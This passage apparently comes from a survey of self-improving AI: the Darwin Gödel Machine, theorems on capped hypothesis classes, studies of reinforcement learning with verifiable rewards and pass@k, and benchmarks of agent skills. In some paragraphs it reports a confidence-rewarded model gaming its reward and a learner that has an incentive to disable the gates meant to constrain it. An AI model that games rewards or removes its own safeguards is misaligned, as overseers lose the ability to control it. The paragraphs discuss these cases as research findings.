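1. The system selects an agent from its archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be chosen, agents that already have many working descendants are less likely, and every agent has some chance.
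2. The selected agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Admission to the archive depends on something like survival, while the test scores mainly affect which agents have descendants. The test records also influence what an agent tries next, so they provide much more information than the homeostat's relay did.

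After 80 rounds, the best agent had raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained new operations, such as replacing part of a file when before they could only replace all of it. They had also learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a language model choose the best one.

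Many of these changes also helped outside the conditions that produced them. Zhang and colleagues ran the agent code from the SWE-bench run with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it solved 59.5% of the problems, compared with 19.0% for the original agent code with the same model. That agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weaker, raising the score from 20.0% to 24.5%.

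Two comparisons tested the system with one part removed. In the first, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in coding could not make later modifications better. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The second had no archive, so each agent could modify only the latest working version, and one bad change made further progress harder. With the archive, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

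Neither comparison removed the test scores. An experiment could remove them by choosing parents at random and hiding the test records, while still requiring each new agent to be able to edit code. Agents would probably continue to acquire new tools, because the language model can suggest tools a programmer might need without seeing any scores, but it is unclear how many of them would help.

The process that selects parents and maintains the archive stayed fixed. Several later systems change how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides its search by a measure based on clades (an agent and its descendants), so a mediocre agent could be worth modifying if its descendants do well. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes a different part of the system editable. In the original system, people wrote the mechanism that produces instructions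 for the next modification, and the agents could not change it. A hyperagent combines that mechanism and the task code in one program that can rewrite all of itself. It keeps the archive-based search, so it still works within a structure that people designed.

People also set the direction of more ambitious efforts to automate AI research. OpenAI wrote in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that people still set its research priorities.

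### When a growing hypothesis class outruns the data

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that a learner can lose distribution-free learnability even if it tests every change it makes to itself. A hypothesis class has this guarantee if, for any desired accuracy and any confidence short of certainty, some fixed number of examples is enough for a learner to find, with that confidence, a predictor within that accuracy of the best in the class. The same number must work for every data source.

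A class of yes-or-no predictors has this property exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that labels numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative by the sign of a polynomial. A straight line can label two points in all four possible ways, but it can't label three points positive, negative, positive, because it crosses zero at most once. In general, a polynomial of degree *d* crosses zero at most *d* times, so it can label *d* + 1 points in every way but not *d* + 2 points with alternating labels. Its VC dimension is therefore *d* + 1.

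With *m* training examples and a VC dimension of at most *K*, the difference between a predictor's error in training and its true error is, with probability 1 − *δ*, at most about

√((*K* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *m*),

multiplied by a constant. The table sets the constant to 1 for illustration, with 1,000 examples and *δ* = 0.05.

| Degree | VC dimension | Largest likely difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 |
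| 9 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

Now suppose the learner adds one to the degree of its polynomial whenever this improves its score on its training data. If the labels come from coin tosses, a higher degree will often fit them a little better, and a polynomial of degree 999 can fit all 1,000 perfectly. The learner's training error is then zero, while its true error is still one half. It had an evaluative signal in favour of every change, and that signal was accurate about the examples it measured.

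The learner in this example can also switch between update rules, such as different forms of gradient descent. Switching changes how it searches for a polynomial but not which polynomials it could find, so the VC dimension stays the same.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps distribution-free learnability if and only if the union of all the hypothesis classes it could reach by following its own policy for changing itself has a finite VC dimension. The union has a VC dimension of 21 if the polynomial degree can never exceed 20, so the guarantee holds. If the degree can rise without limit, the dimension is infinite and no number of examples is enough for every source of data.

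Limiting each class separately isn't enough. A learner might have only one predictor at a time but be able to replace it with any other. Each class then has a VC dimension of zero, since a single predictor can label a point in only one way, but the union of the classes contains every possible predictor. This union is a larger fixed space of the kind in the redescription argument, and its size affects how much data the learner needs.

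### Two gates

To keep the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting a change. The first uses a validation set, a separate sample of data that the learner doesn't train on:

- **Validation margin.** The new predictor's error on the validation set must be lower than the old one's by at least 2*ε* + *τ*. Here *ε* is the largest likely difference between validation error and true error for any predictor the learner is allowed to use, and *τ* is the smallest improvement worth accepting.
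- **Capacity cap.** The new hypothesis class must lie within a larger family that someone fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*. The cap can be higher when there is more training data.

Suppose the cap is 10, so the learner can use polynomials up to degree 9, and the validation set has 10,000 examples. With the same illustrative constant and confidence as before, *ε* is about 0.036. If *τ* is 0.01, a change must lower the validation error by at least 0.082. The learner would reject a change that lowered it from 0.30 to 0.25 but accept one that lowered it to 0.20. For the accepted change, the old predictor's true error is probably at least 0.264 and the new one's at most 0.236, so the change very likely lowers the true error.

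The margin *ε* can be small for every source of data only if the VC dimension is capped. Without a cap, some reachable predictor may happen to fit the validation set and little else, and a learner that keeps testing changes on the same set may eventually find it. An evaluative signal therefore doesn't by itself make revision safe for learning, even if it is genuine and comes from data the learner never trained on.

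A learner with plenty of data could instead draw a fresh validation set for every change. With a suitable margin, it could then tell whether the change was an improvement, however large the hypothesis class was. But it still wouldn't know whether it had enough training data to find a nearly optimal predictor in the new class.

The gates also limit how long revision can continue, because each accepted change lowers the true error by at least *τ*. If the error starts at 0.30, the best predictor in the permitted family has an error of 0.05, and *τ* is 0.01, the learner can accept at most 25 changes. To continue after that, it needs a larger family and enough data to justify one. Similarly, the cook in Zhu and Van Roy's example had to open new jars at a suitable rate.

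The Darwin Gödel Machine has neither gate. Its agents write Python, which can express any computation, and they don't need to show a minimum improvement to enter the archive. One might therefore expect the best agent to score higher on the problems used to evaluate agents during the run than on the full benchmark. On Polyglot, it scored 38.0% on the 50 problems used during the run and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the smaller set wasn't easier for it. With only 50 problems, though, the gap could also be due to chance.

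### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers prediction from examples drawn independently from one unchanging source, so it does not cover a robot whose actions affect what it sees next. Errors must be on a bounded scale, and the training and validation sets must be independent of each other. If a learner changes several parts of itself at once, the cap must apply to everything the combined changes make possible. The gates' guarantee also assumes that the learner always finds the best-fitting predictor in its current class.

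Wang and colleagues assume that the learner makes a change only when it can prove an immediate gain in its own utility, much like a Gödel machine with a short time horizon. They show that such a learner will increase its capacity to infinity if it can always find a larger class that fits at least as well and if its utility function rewards size for its own sake. Rewarding size in this way is quite artificial. Without that reward, a learner can still grow beyond any limit, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

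The guarantee is also very demanding, because it has to hold for the worst possible source of data. Large neural networks often do much better than such bounds imply, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and losing the guarantee doesn't mean that learning will fail. Unlimited polynomials also satisfy a weaker guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) that a learner can handle polynomials of every degree if it penalises higher degrees and if the number of examples it needs may depend on which polynomial it is trying to match. The penalty serves a similar purpose to the marginal likelihood. Growth can therefore be controlled with a fixed cap or with a penalty that rises with each addition.

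Either method works only if the learner can't switch it off. A learner optimizing its score has an incentive to loosen a cap that blocks a promising change. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the gates stay fixed, or that every permitted change to them preserve the limit on what the learner can reach. Whatever protects the gates needs protection too, and they don't claim to have solved this regress. One way to stop it is to keep the gates where the learner can't modify them, as Nivel and colleagues did with the management of AERA's motivations. A hyperagent can rewrite the procedure that generates its own modifications, so it could remove a cap written into that procedure.

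## Whether language models widen their own abilities

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code around a language model but never changes the model. Training does change it, and one common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations with a known solution or code that has to pass a set of tests:

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem, often eight, choosing its words partly at random.
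2. A verifier, which is a procedure outside the model's own judgement, checks whether each solution is correct.
3. The training program makes the correct solutions more probable and the incorrect ones less probable.

After this training, models solve more problems on the first attempt. They may have learned to write solutions they could not write before. Or they may now write solutions more often that they used to find only occasionally, in which case training has improved how they choose without giving them new options.

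### What a model can solve in many attempts

Researchers try to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Two imaginary models show why the number of attempts matters.

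| Attempts per problem | Model that solves every problem 5% of the time | Model that always solves 90% of problems and never solves the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 16 | 56% | 90% |
| 64 | 96% | 90% |

The second model is the better choice for a single answer. But the first can solve problems that the second can't, and it overtakes the second after about 45 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in real models. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models they were trained from caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9%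 more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

A model given many attempts at a mathematics problem might reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved in one collection. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and had written at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The trained model had also solved 25 and had written at least one valid solution for 23. They concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did widen that range.

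The best-known reply is that such training usually stops too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. On some puzzles, the trained model succeeded on every attempt while the original always failed. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, though, the trained model's score over many attempts stayed level or fell. The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. A base model already trained on a great deal of mathematics may have little left to learn there, but more to learn from unfamiliar kinds of puzzle.

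### How a model can gain and lose solutions at once

The pattern that Yue and colleagues found has continued to appear. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run with a 14-billion-parameter model in which the score rose by 2.1 percentage points at one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% at 64 attempts. If the test had thirty problems, that fall would be a single problem.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems rather than averages. Early in training, a 7-billion-parameter model became able to solve some problems that its base version had failed in all 256 attempts. But it stopped solving a larger number that the base version had sometimes solved, so the total number it could solve fell.

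In their explanation, if one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds during training, a rough estimate of the model's success rate is 1/8. At that rate, the model is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so more practice on this problem can add almost nothing to its score at 256 attempts. Practice can still make the model favour its usual solutions over rarer ones, which other problems may need. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the model's average on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% at one attempt, while its average at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

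Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests. The verifier had no correct solutions to reward, so training could only make the model's mistakes less probable, which left more probability for other answers. The homeostat's relay similarly moved the machine off settings that didn't work without indicating which setting would.

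They turned this into a training method called BBG, which gives the most weight to problems with no successes in eight attempts and skips problems with four or more successes. The table compares BBG with GRPO, a standard method.

| Test and number of attempts | Base model | GRPO | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 1 attempt | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| MATH-500, 256 attempts | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
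| AIME 2025, 1 attempt | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| AIME 2025, 256 attempts | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

BBG was slightly less accurate with one attempt but avoided the usual loss with 256 attempts. The evidence that it widened the model's range is weaker. It led the base model by three of the thirty problems on AIME 2025, and on the two other tests it only matched the base model with 256 attempts, to within 0.2 points. All the experiments used models of about the same size and a single set of training problems.

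*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) argues that some loss is unavoidable. In this theory, a language model spreads its attempts over a list of strategies and uses the same list for every problem. Suppose algebra solves eight of ten problems and drawing a diagram solves the other two. Training favours algebra because it succeeds more often.

| | Algebra 50%, diagrams 50% | Algebra 99%, diagrams 1% |
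|---|---|---|
| Score at 1 attempt | 50% | 79% |
| Score at 64 attempts | 100% | 89% |

Liu proves that if each of a model's two strategies is the only way to solve some of the problems, any change that raises its score on a single attempt makes at least one problem less likely to be solved. The result depends on this condition, because if the model also had a third strategy that worked nearly as well as the best one on every problem, it could shift its attempts to that strategy and lose nothing.

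The theorem can't settle whether training adds strategies, although Liu presents it as settling the dispute. It assumes that the list of strategies and each one's chance of solving each problem stay fixed, so it describes a learner that only chooses among existing strategies. If training taught a model a better way to draw diagrams, the theorem would no longer apply. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a more cautious version of the claim, that training without outside exploration mainly changes how often a model produces what it could already produce.

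### What pass@k shows about a choice space

Pass@k fits the definition of revision relative to a budget, because *k* is a budget. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in a single attempt from 5% to 96%. If the model has only one attempt, training has made the solution an alternative it can rely on. But with 64 attempts, it could already rely on finding the solution before training. The two sides can therefore agree on what training did to the model and still disagree about whether its abilities grew, if they have different budgets in mind.

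Making 64 attempts at a problem is also much less useful without a verifier, because knowing that one of 64 proofs is probably valid helps little if you can't tell which one.

A model can fail every attempt at a problem it is able to solve. If it solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some problems that seem to become solvable may therefore be ones the model could already solve, but only rarely. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that choosing words at random would eventually produce any solution, as Perfors's typewriter would eventually produce *The Tempest*. They limit their claim to numbers of attempts that are practical to make.

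Pass@k also counts only whether a model solves a problem, regardless of the method. If a model learns a second way to prove a theorem that it could already prove, its choice space grows but its pass@k stays the same. Researchers would have to read and classify the solutions to detect the change.

### Rewards from votes, confidence and chance

All this training uses correct answers or tests, but in 2025 several groups trained models without them. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues had a model answer each question many times and rewarded the answers that agreed with the most common one. They report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, improved from about 13% to about 40% on AIME 2024, a set of thirty competition problems. The model trained on the test questions but never saw their answers.

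A vote can help a good deal without teaching the model anything new. Suppose that on 60% of questions a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters the rest over many wrong ones. On the other 40% of questions, it gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. Its score at one attempt is

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 28%.

Suppose a language model's most common answer is correct on 60% of questions, and it would solve nearly every question at least once in 64 attempts. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its score on a single attempt rises to 60%, but it no longer solves more questions when given more attempts. Researchers call this sharpening, because the model concentrates its probability on answers it already favoured.

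In *TTRL*, the trained model also did better than a majority vote of the original model's answers. Sharpening the answers to each question separately doesn't explain this, but practice on one question may have changed the votes on others. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues found that training on majority votes at first worked about as well as training on correct answers, but accuracy collapsed when they continued for longer. The model had learned to give the same answer to every question, so its answers always matched the majority.

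Intuitor, which Xuandong Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), rewards a model for being confident. At each word, it calculates how far the model's probabilities for the next word are from treating all words as equally likely, and then averages over the answer. With a vocabulary of *n* words and probabilities *p*ᵢ, the reward for one word is

(1/*n*) Σ ln(1 / (*n* *p*ᵢ)).

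If there were only four words, equal probabilities would earn 0, while probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would earn 0.43. Raising the first to 0.97 and lowering the others to 0.01 each would earn 2.08. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

A 3-billion-parameter model rewarded for its own confidence improved from about 54% to 61% on MATH-500, compared with 64% for training with correct answers. This reward can work because models tend to be more confident when they are right, but a model can also raise its confidence without getting more answers right. When Zhao and colleagues kept the scoring model fixed during training, the learner began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers because it could write that part with great confidence. Scoring with the current version of the model prevented this. In *No Free Lunch*, Yanzhi Zhang and colleagues (2025)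 nevertheless found that similar confidence rewards helped at first but later made models perform worse than before training.

Shao, Li and colleagues went further in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) and assigned rewards at random. The table gives the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

| What the program rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The most common answer | 27.1 |
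| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Solutions chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about the quality of a solution, so this improvement came without an evaluative signal. However, it depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues explain the difference by what Qwen had learned earlier. It often wrote code to work through problems, even though it couldn't run the code, and its answers were more accurate when it used code this way. Training made this habit more common whatever the reward. They trace the effect of random rewards to a limit in the training method, which typically stops a word's probability from rising by more than about 20% of its current value in one update. A word with a probability of 1% can then rise only to 1.2%, but for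 a word at 90% the limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach. The limit therefore favours what the model already does often. When the researchers switched it off, the gains from random rewards disappeared.

There are two other reasons to discount the gains. First, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably been trained on problems from the MATH-500 test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60% of the text of these problems, and it completed more than half of them word for word. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards helped. Second, Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gain from short training to models learning to display their answers in the format the grader accepts. When they accepted an answer in any of the boxes that a model drew around its results, this change alone raised the base model's scores on every test.

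### When checking is easier than answering

A model can learn from its own judgement if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this difference the generation-verification gap. To measure it, they have a model write answers and rate them, then calculate how much accuracy improves when the higher-rated answers are given more weight.

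For example, suppose half of a model's answers are right, and when it judges them, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 40 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so 67% of the accepted answers are right and the gap is 17 percentage points. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, and training on the accepted answers would teach it nothing about which are right.

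Song and colleagues found that the gap, relative to the room for improvement, tended to grow with the amount of computation originally used to train the model. They found no useful gap for factual questions, which makes sense because a model that doesn't know when a king died can't check a date either. Self-training stopped helping after a few rounds, and the answers became less varied. Even with a perfect judge, filtering can't yield a right answer to a problem if the model hasn't produced one.

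Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind considers how far such a process could go in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He imagines a closed system, which receives nothing from outside once it has started, and an outside observer who judges whether it is improving. In his account, the system can master any ability the observer cares about if it meets three conditions:

- Its feedback is informative enough and agrees with the observer's standard.
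- Its experience covers a broad enough range of data.
- It has enough capacity and computing power.

The first condition is hard to meet because the observer is outside the system and can't correct the feedback. A majority vote, for example, can end up rewarding the same answer to every question, so that it still gives a clear result but one unrelated to the mathematics. The second condition is hard to meet because the system learns from its own output, so training that narrows the output also narrows what the system can learn from next.

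Schaul proposes that systems play many "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and a way of scoring the players. This divides the problem up, but someone or something still has to choose games whose scores reward abilities the observer wants. His conditions concern improvement towards a standard, so they leave open whether a closed system could acquire new abilities that nobody asked for.

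### Tasks that a computer can check

Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, meets the first condition more securely. One language model both proposes problems and solves them, with no problems written by people, but a Python interpreter, a program that runs code, determines the correct results. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and an output. For example, the program might reverse a list and then delete its first item, which turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 1]. The model can practise on this in three ways:

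| Type of problem | What the model sees | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input | The output |
| Abduction | The program and the output | An input that produces it |
| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs | A program that fits them and further examples |

For abduction, [1, 2, 9] would be as good an answer as [1, 2, 3], because the interpreter only checks that the program returns [2, 1].

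The interpreter also rejects proposed programs that crash or give different results on different runs. The model earns a reward for proposing each remaining problem. This reward is 1 minus the model's average success rate at solving the problem, or zero if it always or never succeeds. A problem that it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. Like POET's test for new terrains, this reward favours problems that are difficult but possible.

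A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained in this way gained about 5 points on coding tests and 15 on mathematics tests. On average it did slightly better than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems written or collected by people. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy rather than pass@k at large *k*, so the model could have gained new solutions, become more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, or both.

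Absolute Zero thus removes problems and answers written by humans but keeps a success signal. The interpreter checks answers independently of the model. If a majority vote over the model's own answers replaced it, the model could propose problems, answer them consistently and be wrong about all of them. The method therefore works only where running code can determine whether an answer is correct.

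### Skills as new options

A language-model agent can also gain abilities without changes to the model, by saving written procedures that it can look up later. These "skills" are usually text files, sometimes with programs attached. They resemble options in reinforcement learning.

Voyager, a GPT-4 agent from 2023 that played the video game Minecraft, was an early example. It wrote small programs for tasks such as fighting a zombie, and stored a program in its library only after a second copy of GPT-4 judged from the state of the game that the program had worked. When the researchers removed this check, the number of different items the agent discovered fell by 73%. The check also determined when the agent moved on to a new task, so the figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from storing unchecked programs.

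SkillsBench provides more recent evidence by testing agents on practical tasks with and without skills. One task is to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Hydrologists in the United States have a standard statistical formula for this, and agents that didn't use it nearly always failed. A skill that named the formula and explained how to apply it raised the agents' success rate from 1.9% to 68.5%. Within the limits of the test, the skill gave agents the option of using a method they had hardly ever used before.

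*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three conditions on 84 tasks: no skills, skills written by people, and skills the agent wrote for itself. The skills written by people raised the success rate by an average of 16.2 percentage points across seven combinations of model and agent software. In the five combinations where the agent was also tested with its own skills, those skills lowered the success rate by 1.3 points.

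The researchers added a paragraph to each task instructing the agent to work out what knowledge it needed, write between one and five skill documents, save them, and then use them to solve the task. The agent did all this in one session. It didn't have to try a skill before saving it, and it received no test results while writing the skills. The experiment therefore tests whether a model does better after writing down what it already believes, and it is not very surprising that it didn't. The experiment also doesn't test whether agents build up a lasting repertoire, because each agent used its skills on the task for which it had just written them.

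In a later version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one session wrote the skills, with instructions not to solve the task, and a fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. The table gives success rates from both versions.

| Version and agent | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Prepared skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, average of five | 22.3% | 21.0% | 38.8% |
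| Later version, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Later version, Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Later version, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Bad advice was only one cause of the 8 to 12 point losses, so they are weaker evidence against skills written without feedback than they seem. The researchers examined a small number of attempts, chosen for their extreme results. Most of the Codex and Gemini attempts they read never mentioned the skills, so the skills' contents can't have affected them. Claude Code wrote the skills and solved the task in the same workspace, and on one task writing the skills used up the time for the solution.

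The clearest case of bad advice concerned the weight of a 3D-printed part. The agent wrote in its skill that the measurements were definitely in millimetres, and both solving sessions accepted this and got a weight that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. But ten days after these runs, the maintainers changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading. The best result for self-written skills is equally doubtful. The session that wrote the skill could inspect the web page to be repaired, and it listed the faulty components in the skill, which made the skill an answer key for that one task.

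The measured benefit of prepared skills may also be too high. *SkillsBench Review* points out that in the first version, people wrote the skills alongside the tasks. One skill for comparing hedge funds' holdings mentioned the exact quarters covered by the task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* found that the benefit shrank when agents had to search a collection of 34,000 real skills instead, and almost disappeared in the hardest conditions. Adapting the skills to the task recovered much of the lost benefit if the skills were already reasonably relevant.

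### Skills revised after feedback

*EvoHarnessBench* (2026) compares several ways of producing skills on the same tasks, which makes the role of feedback easier to see.

| How the agent got its skills | Score |
|---|---|
| It had none | 16.9% |
| It wrote them in one go | 11.5% |
| It revised them using its own feedback after each task | 12.8% |
| It revised them using its own feedback after a batch of tasks | 16.2% |
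| It extracted them from records of attempts | 20.0% |
| It revised them using a teacher's feedback after a batch of tasks | 22.1% |

An agent's assessment of its own work was not enough to make its skills worth having, although it helped to collect several tasks before revising. The teacher's feedback gave the best result, but records of attempts accounted for more than half of the gain over having no skills. These records show how the tasks work and can also include error messages and other signs of success or failure, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of seeing what happened from the benefit of knowing whether it succeeded.

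*Write, Execute, Refine* (2026) gives an example of how feedback can reveal particular gaps in an agent's instructions. The agent had to create a file and add up some numbers, and it failed both attempts with its first skill. A revision added an instruction to create the file before writing to it, and one attempt succeeded. A second revision added instructions to collect all the numbers before adding them and to round only the final result, and both attempts succeeded.

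Records of failures seem to be more useful than records of successes for revising an agent's skills. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) revised the same skills using records of failures only, successes only, or both, and selected the best versions. Of the eleven revised skills it selected, nine came from mixed records, two from failures and none from successes. Later rounds of revision did not bring steady improvement. The study describes the process as a search in which a separate test selects which revisions to keep. Feedback therefore enters both when the agent writes a revision and when the test filters it.

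Some systems need more outside feedback than they appear to. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), an agent develops its skills against a verifier that a model wrote, and the real test returns only a pass or fail for each finished skill. The paper describes this as skills and verification evolving together. But *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the released software also gives both the agent and its verifier a background document for each SkillsBench task, which the researchers wrote and checked.

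It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the skills themselves. In *ContinualSkillBench*, agents worked through a hundred related tasks in each of five fields. On average, agents that kept their earlier work and feedback in context did about as well as those that maintained a library of skills. Skills helped mainly with tasks that needed a repeatable procedure or a precise output, and weaker models tended to collect many narrow skills.

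In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrote skills written by experts, with no information about how well they worked. The skills got worse with each round because the model tended to drop whatever it wouldn't have written itself. In the flooding example, that would be the hydrologists' formula, the part of the skill the agent most needed.

The study then used the same tendency to improve skills. Its method, SkillDiff, has the model write its own versions of an expert's skills, then marks everything in the expert's version that the model's versions lack. It also adds a note asking the agent to follow the marked parts as written. On SkillsBench, this raised the success rate by an average of 4.8 points over the unmarked skills, although the expert's wording was unchanged. The marking used no signal of success, but the marked knowledge came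 from people who knew what worked.

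## Arguments that learning needs a standard of success

Every case of learning that seems to lack evaluation may resemble SkillDiff's, with a standard of success to be found in the learner, its designers or its ancestors. Several philosophers and psychologists have argued that learning requires such a standard.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a bird that pecks at various things as it explores, finds red pellets palatable, and learns to pick them out to eat. If someone then dropped a red bead among the pellets and the bird pecked at it, most people would say the bird had made a mistake. The arguments differ about what makes it a mistake.

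### Selection as the source of fit

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. People produce ideas without knowing which will work, and keep the ones that do. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, extend this to every kind of "fit", meaning a match between what a process does and some constraint on it:

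1. A process can fit a constraint through luck, prior guidance or selection.
2. Prior guidance is itself the result of luck or of earlier selection.
3. Luck almost never explains a fit that occurs regularly.
4. Regular fit therefore comes from selection, now or in the past.

On this account, the bird's pecking fits its food supply because it tried many things and kept the behaviour that brought food. If it had hatched already able to recognise pellets, selection among its ancestors would have supplied the guidance.

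Campbell had an explanation for why much learning doesn't look blind. As Principia Cybernetica, a website about cybernetics, describes it, knowledge that has survived earlier tests can act as a "vicarious selector", which rejects bad trials before the environment does. For example, a bird that knows pellets are round doesn't need to peck at every red leaf.

The argument is about fit, however, so it doesn't apply to every change in a choice space. If the bird began to peck at shadows, it would have a new behaviour, but there would be no fit to explain. The argument is also consistent with selection that happened entirely in the past. Chen's learner, for example, worked out the rule for valid addresses by solving equations, without trying out rules and discarding the failures. Bickhard and Campbell could reply that mathematicians developed the method for solving equations by trial and error.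 That may be true, but that selection would have happened centuries before the learner existed, and it doesn't establish which signals the learner needs now.

Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that the dispute over Campbell's theory has lasted more than half a century because neither side defined creativity or blindness. He describes an idea by how likely someone is to produce it at first, how useful it turns out to be, and what the person already knows about its usefulness. He argues that the more "sighted" an idea is, the less creative it is. This allows a narrower version of Campbell's claim, in which someone who solves an equation by a reliable method may gain something useful without blind variation but isn't being very creative.

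### Errors that the learner can detect

The philosopher Mark Bickhard requires a standard inside the learner. His argument in Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A state represents something for a system only if it could be wrong for that system, and not merely in the eyes of an observer.
2. It can be wrong for the system only if the system is able to detect the error.
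3. If a system changes its representations without being able to detect errors, the result was designed in beforehand.
4. A system can therefore learn new representations only if it can detect its own errors.

Many theories hold that a state in the bird's visual system represents pellets because the two are correlated. Bickhard objects that the bird could never use this correlation to discover a mistake. The bird would have to compare what its visual state is responding to now with what that state is supposed to respond to, and its only information about either comes through the same state.

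He proposes that representations concern what the system can do and which internal state will follow. The sight of something red indicates to the bird that it can peck and will then enter the state that eating produces. When it pecks the bead, it doesn't enter that state. This mismatch occurs within the bird, so it can change what the bird does next even though nothing in the bird describes a bead.

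This standard is fairly easy to meet, because the bird needs only an expectation that can fail, not a reward or a teacher. A program like AXIOM, whose predictions about its own actions can fail, seems to meet it. Bickhard thinks that a neural network that only sorts inputs does not. When such a network classifies a fox as a cat, it makes an error only by our standard.

The weakest step is the claim about design. A learner that follows the Chinese restaurant process adds categories without detecting errors. Bickhard could reply that its designer built in the outcome, but the designer supplied only a rule, and the resulting categories depend on chance and the data. If supplying a rule counted as building in the outcome, the outcome of learning from errors would be built in too, since evolution or an engineer has to supply the rule for responding to an error. Bickhard's reply would also be much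 like Fodor's argument that concepts are innate.

The argument supports a narrower conclusion, that a learner unable to detect errors can't find out that its new categories are bad. It can still acquire new categories, and an observer may find them useful.

### When whatever seems right is right

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The sensation has no outward signs, so on each occasion he has only his own impression that it is the same one as before. Wittgenstein remarks that whatever seems right to him will then be right, and that this means we can't talk about "right" here at all. Applied to learning, the argument is:

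1. Following a rule correctly is different from seeming to oneself to follow it correctly.
2. If a learner's present impression is the only check on what it does, nothing could separate the two.
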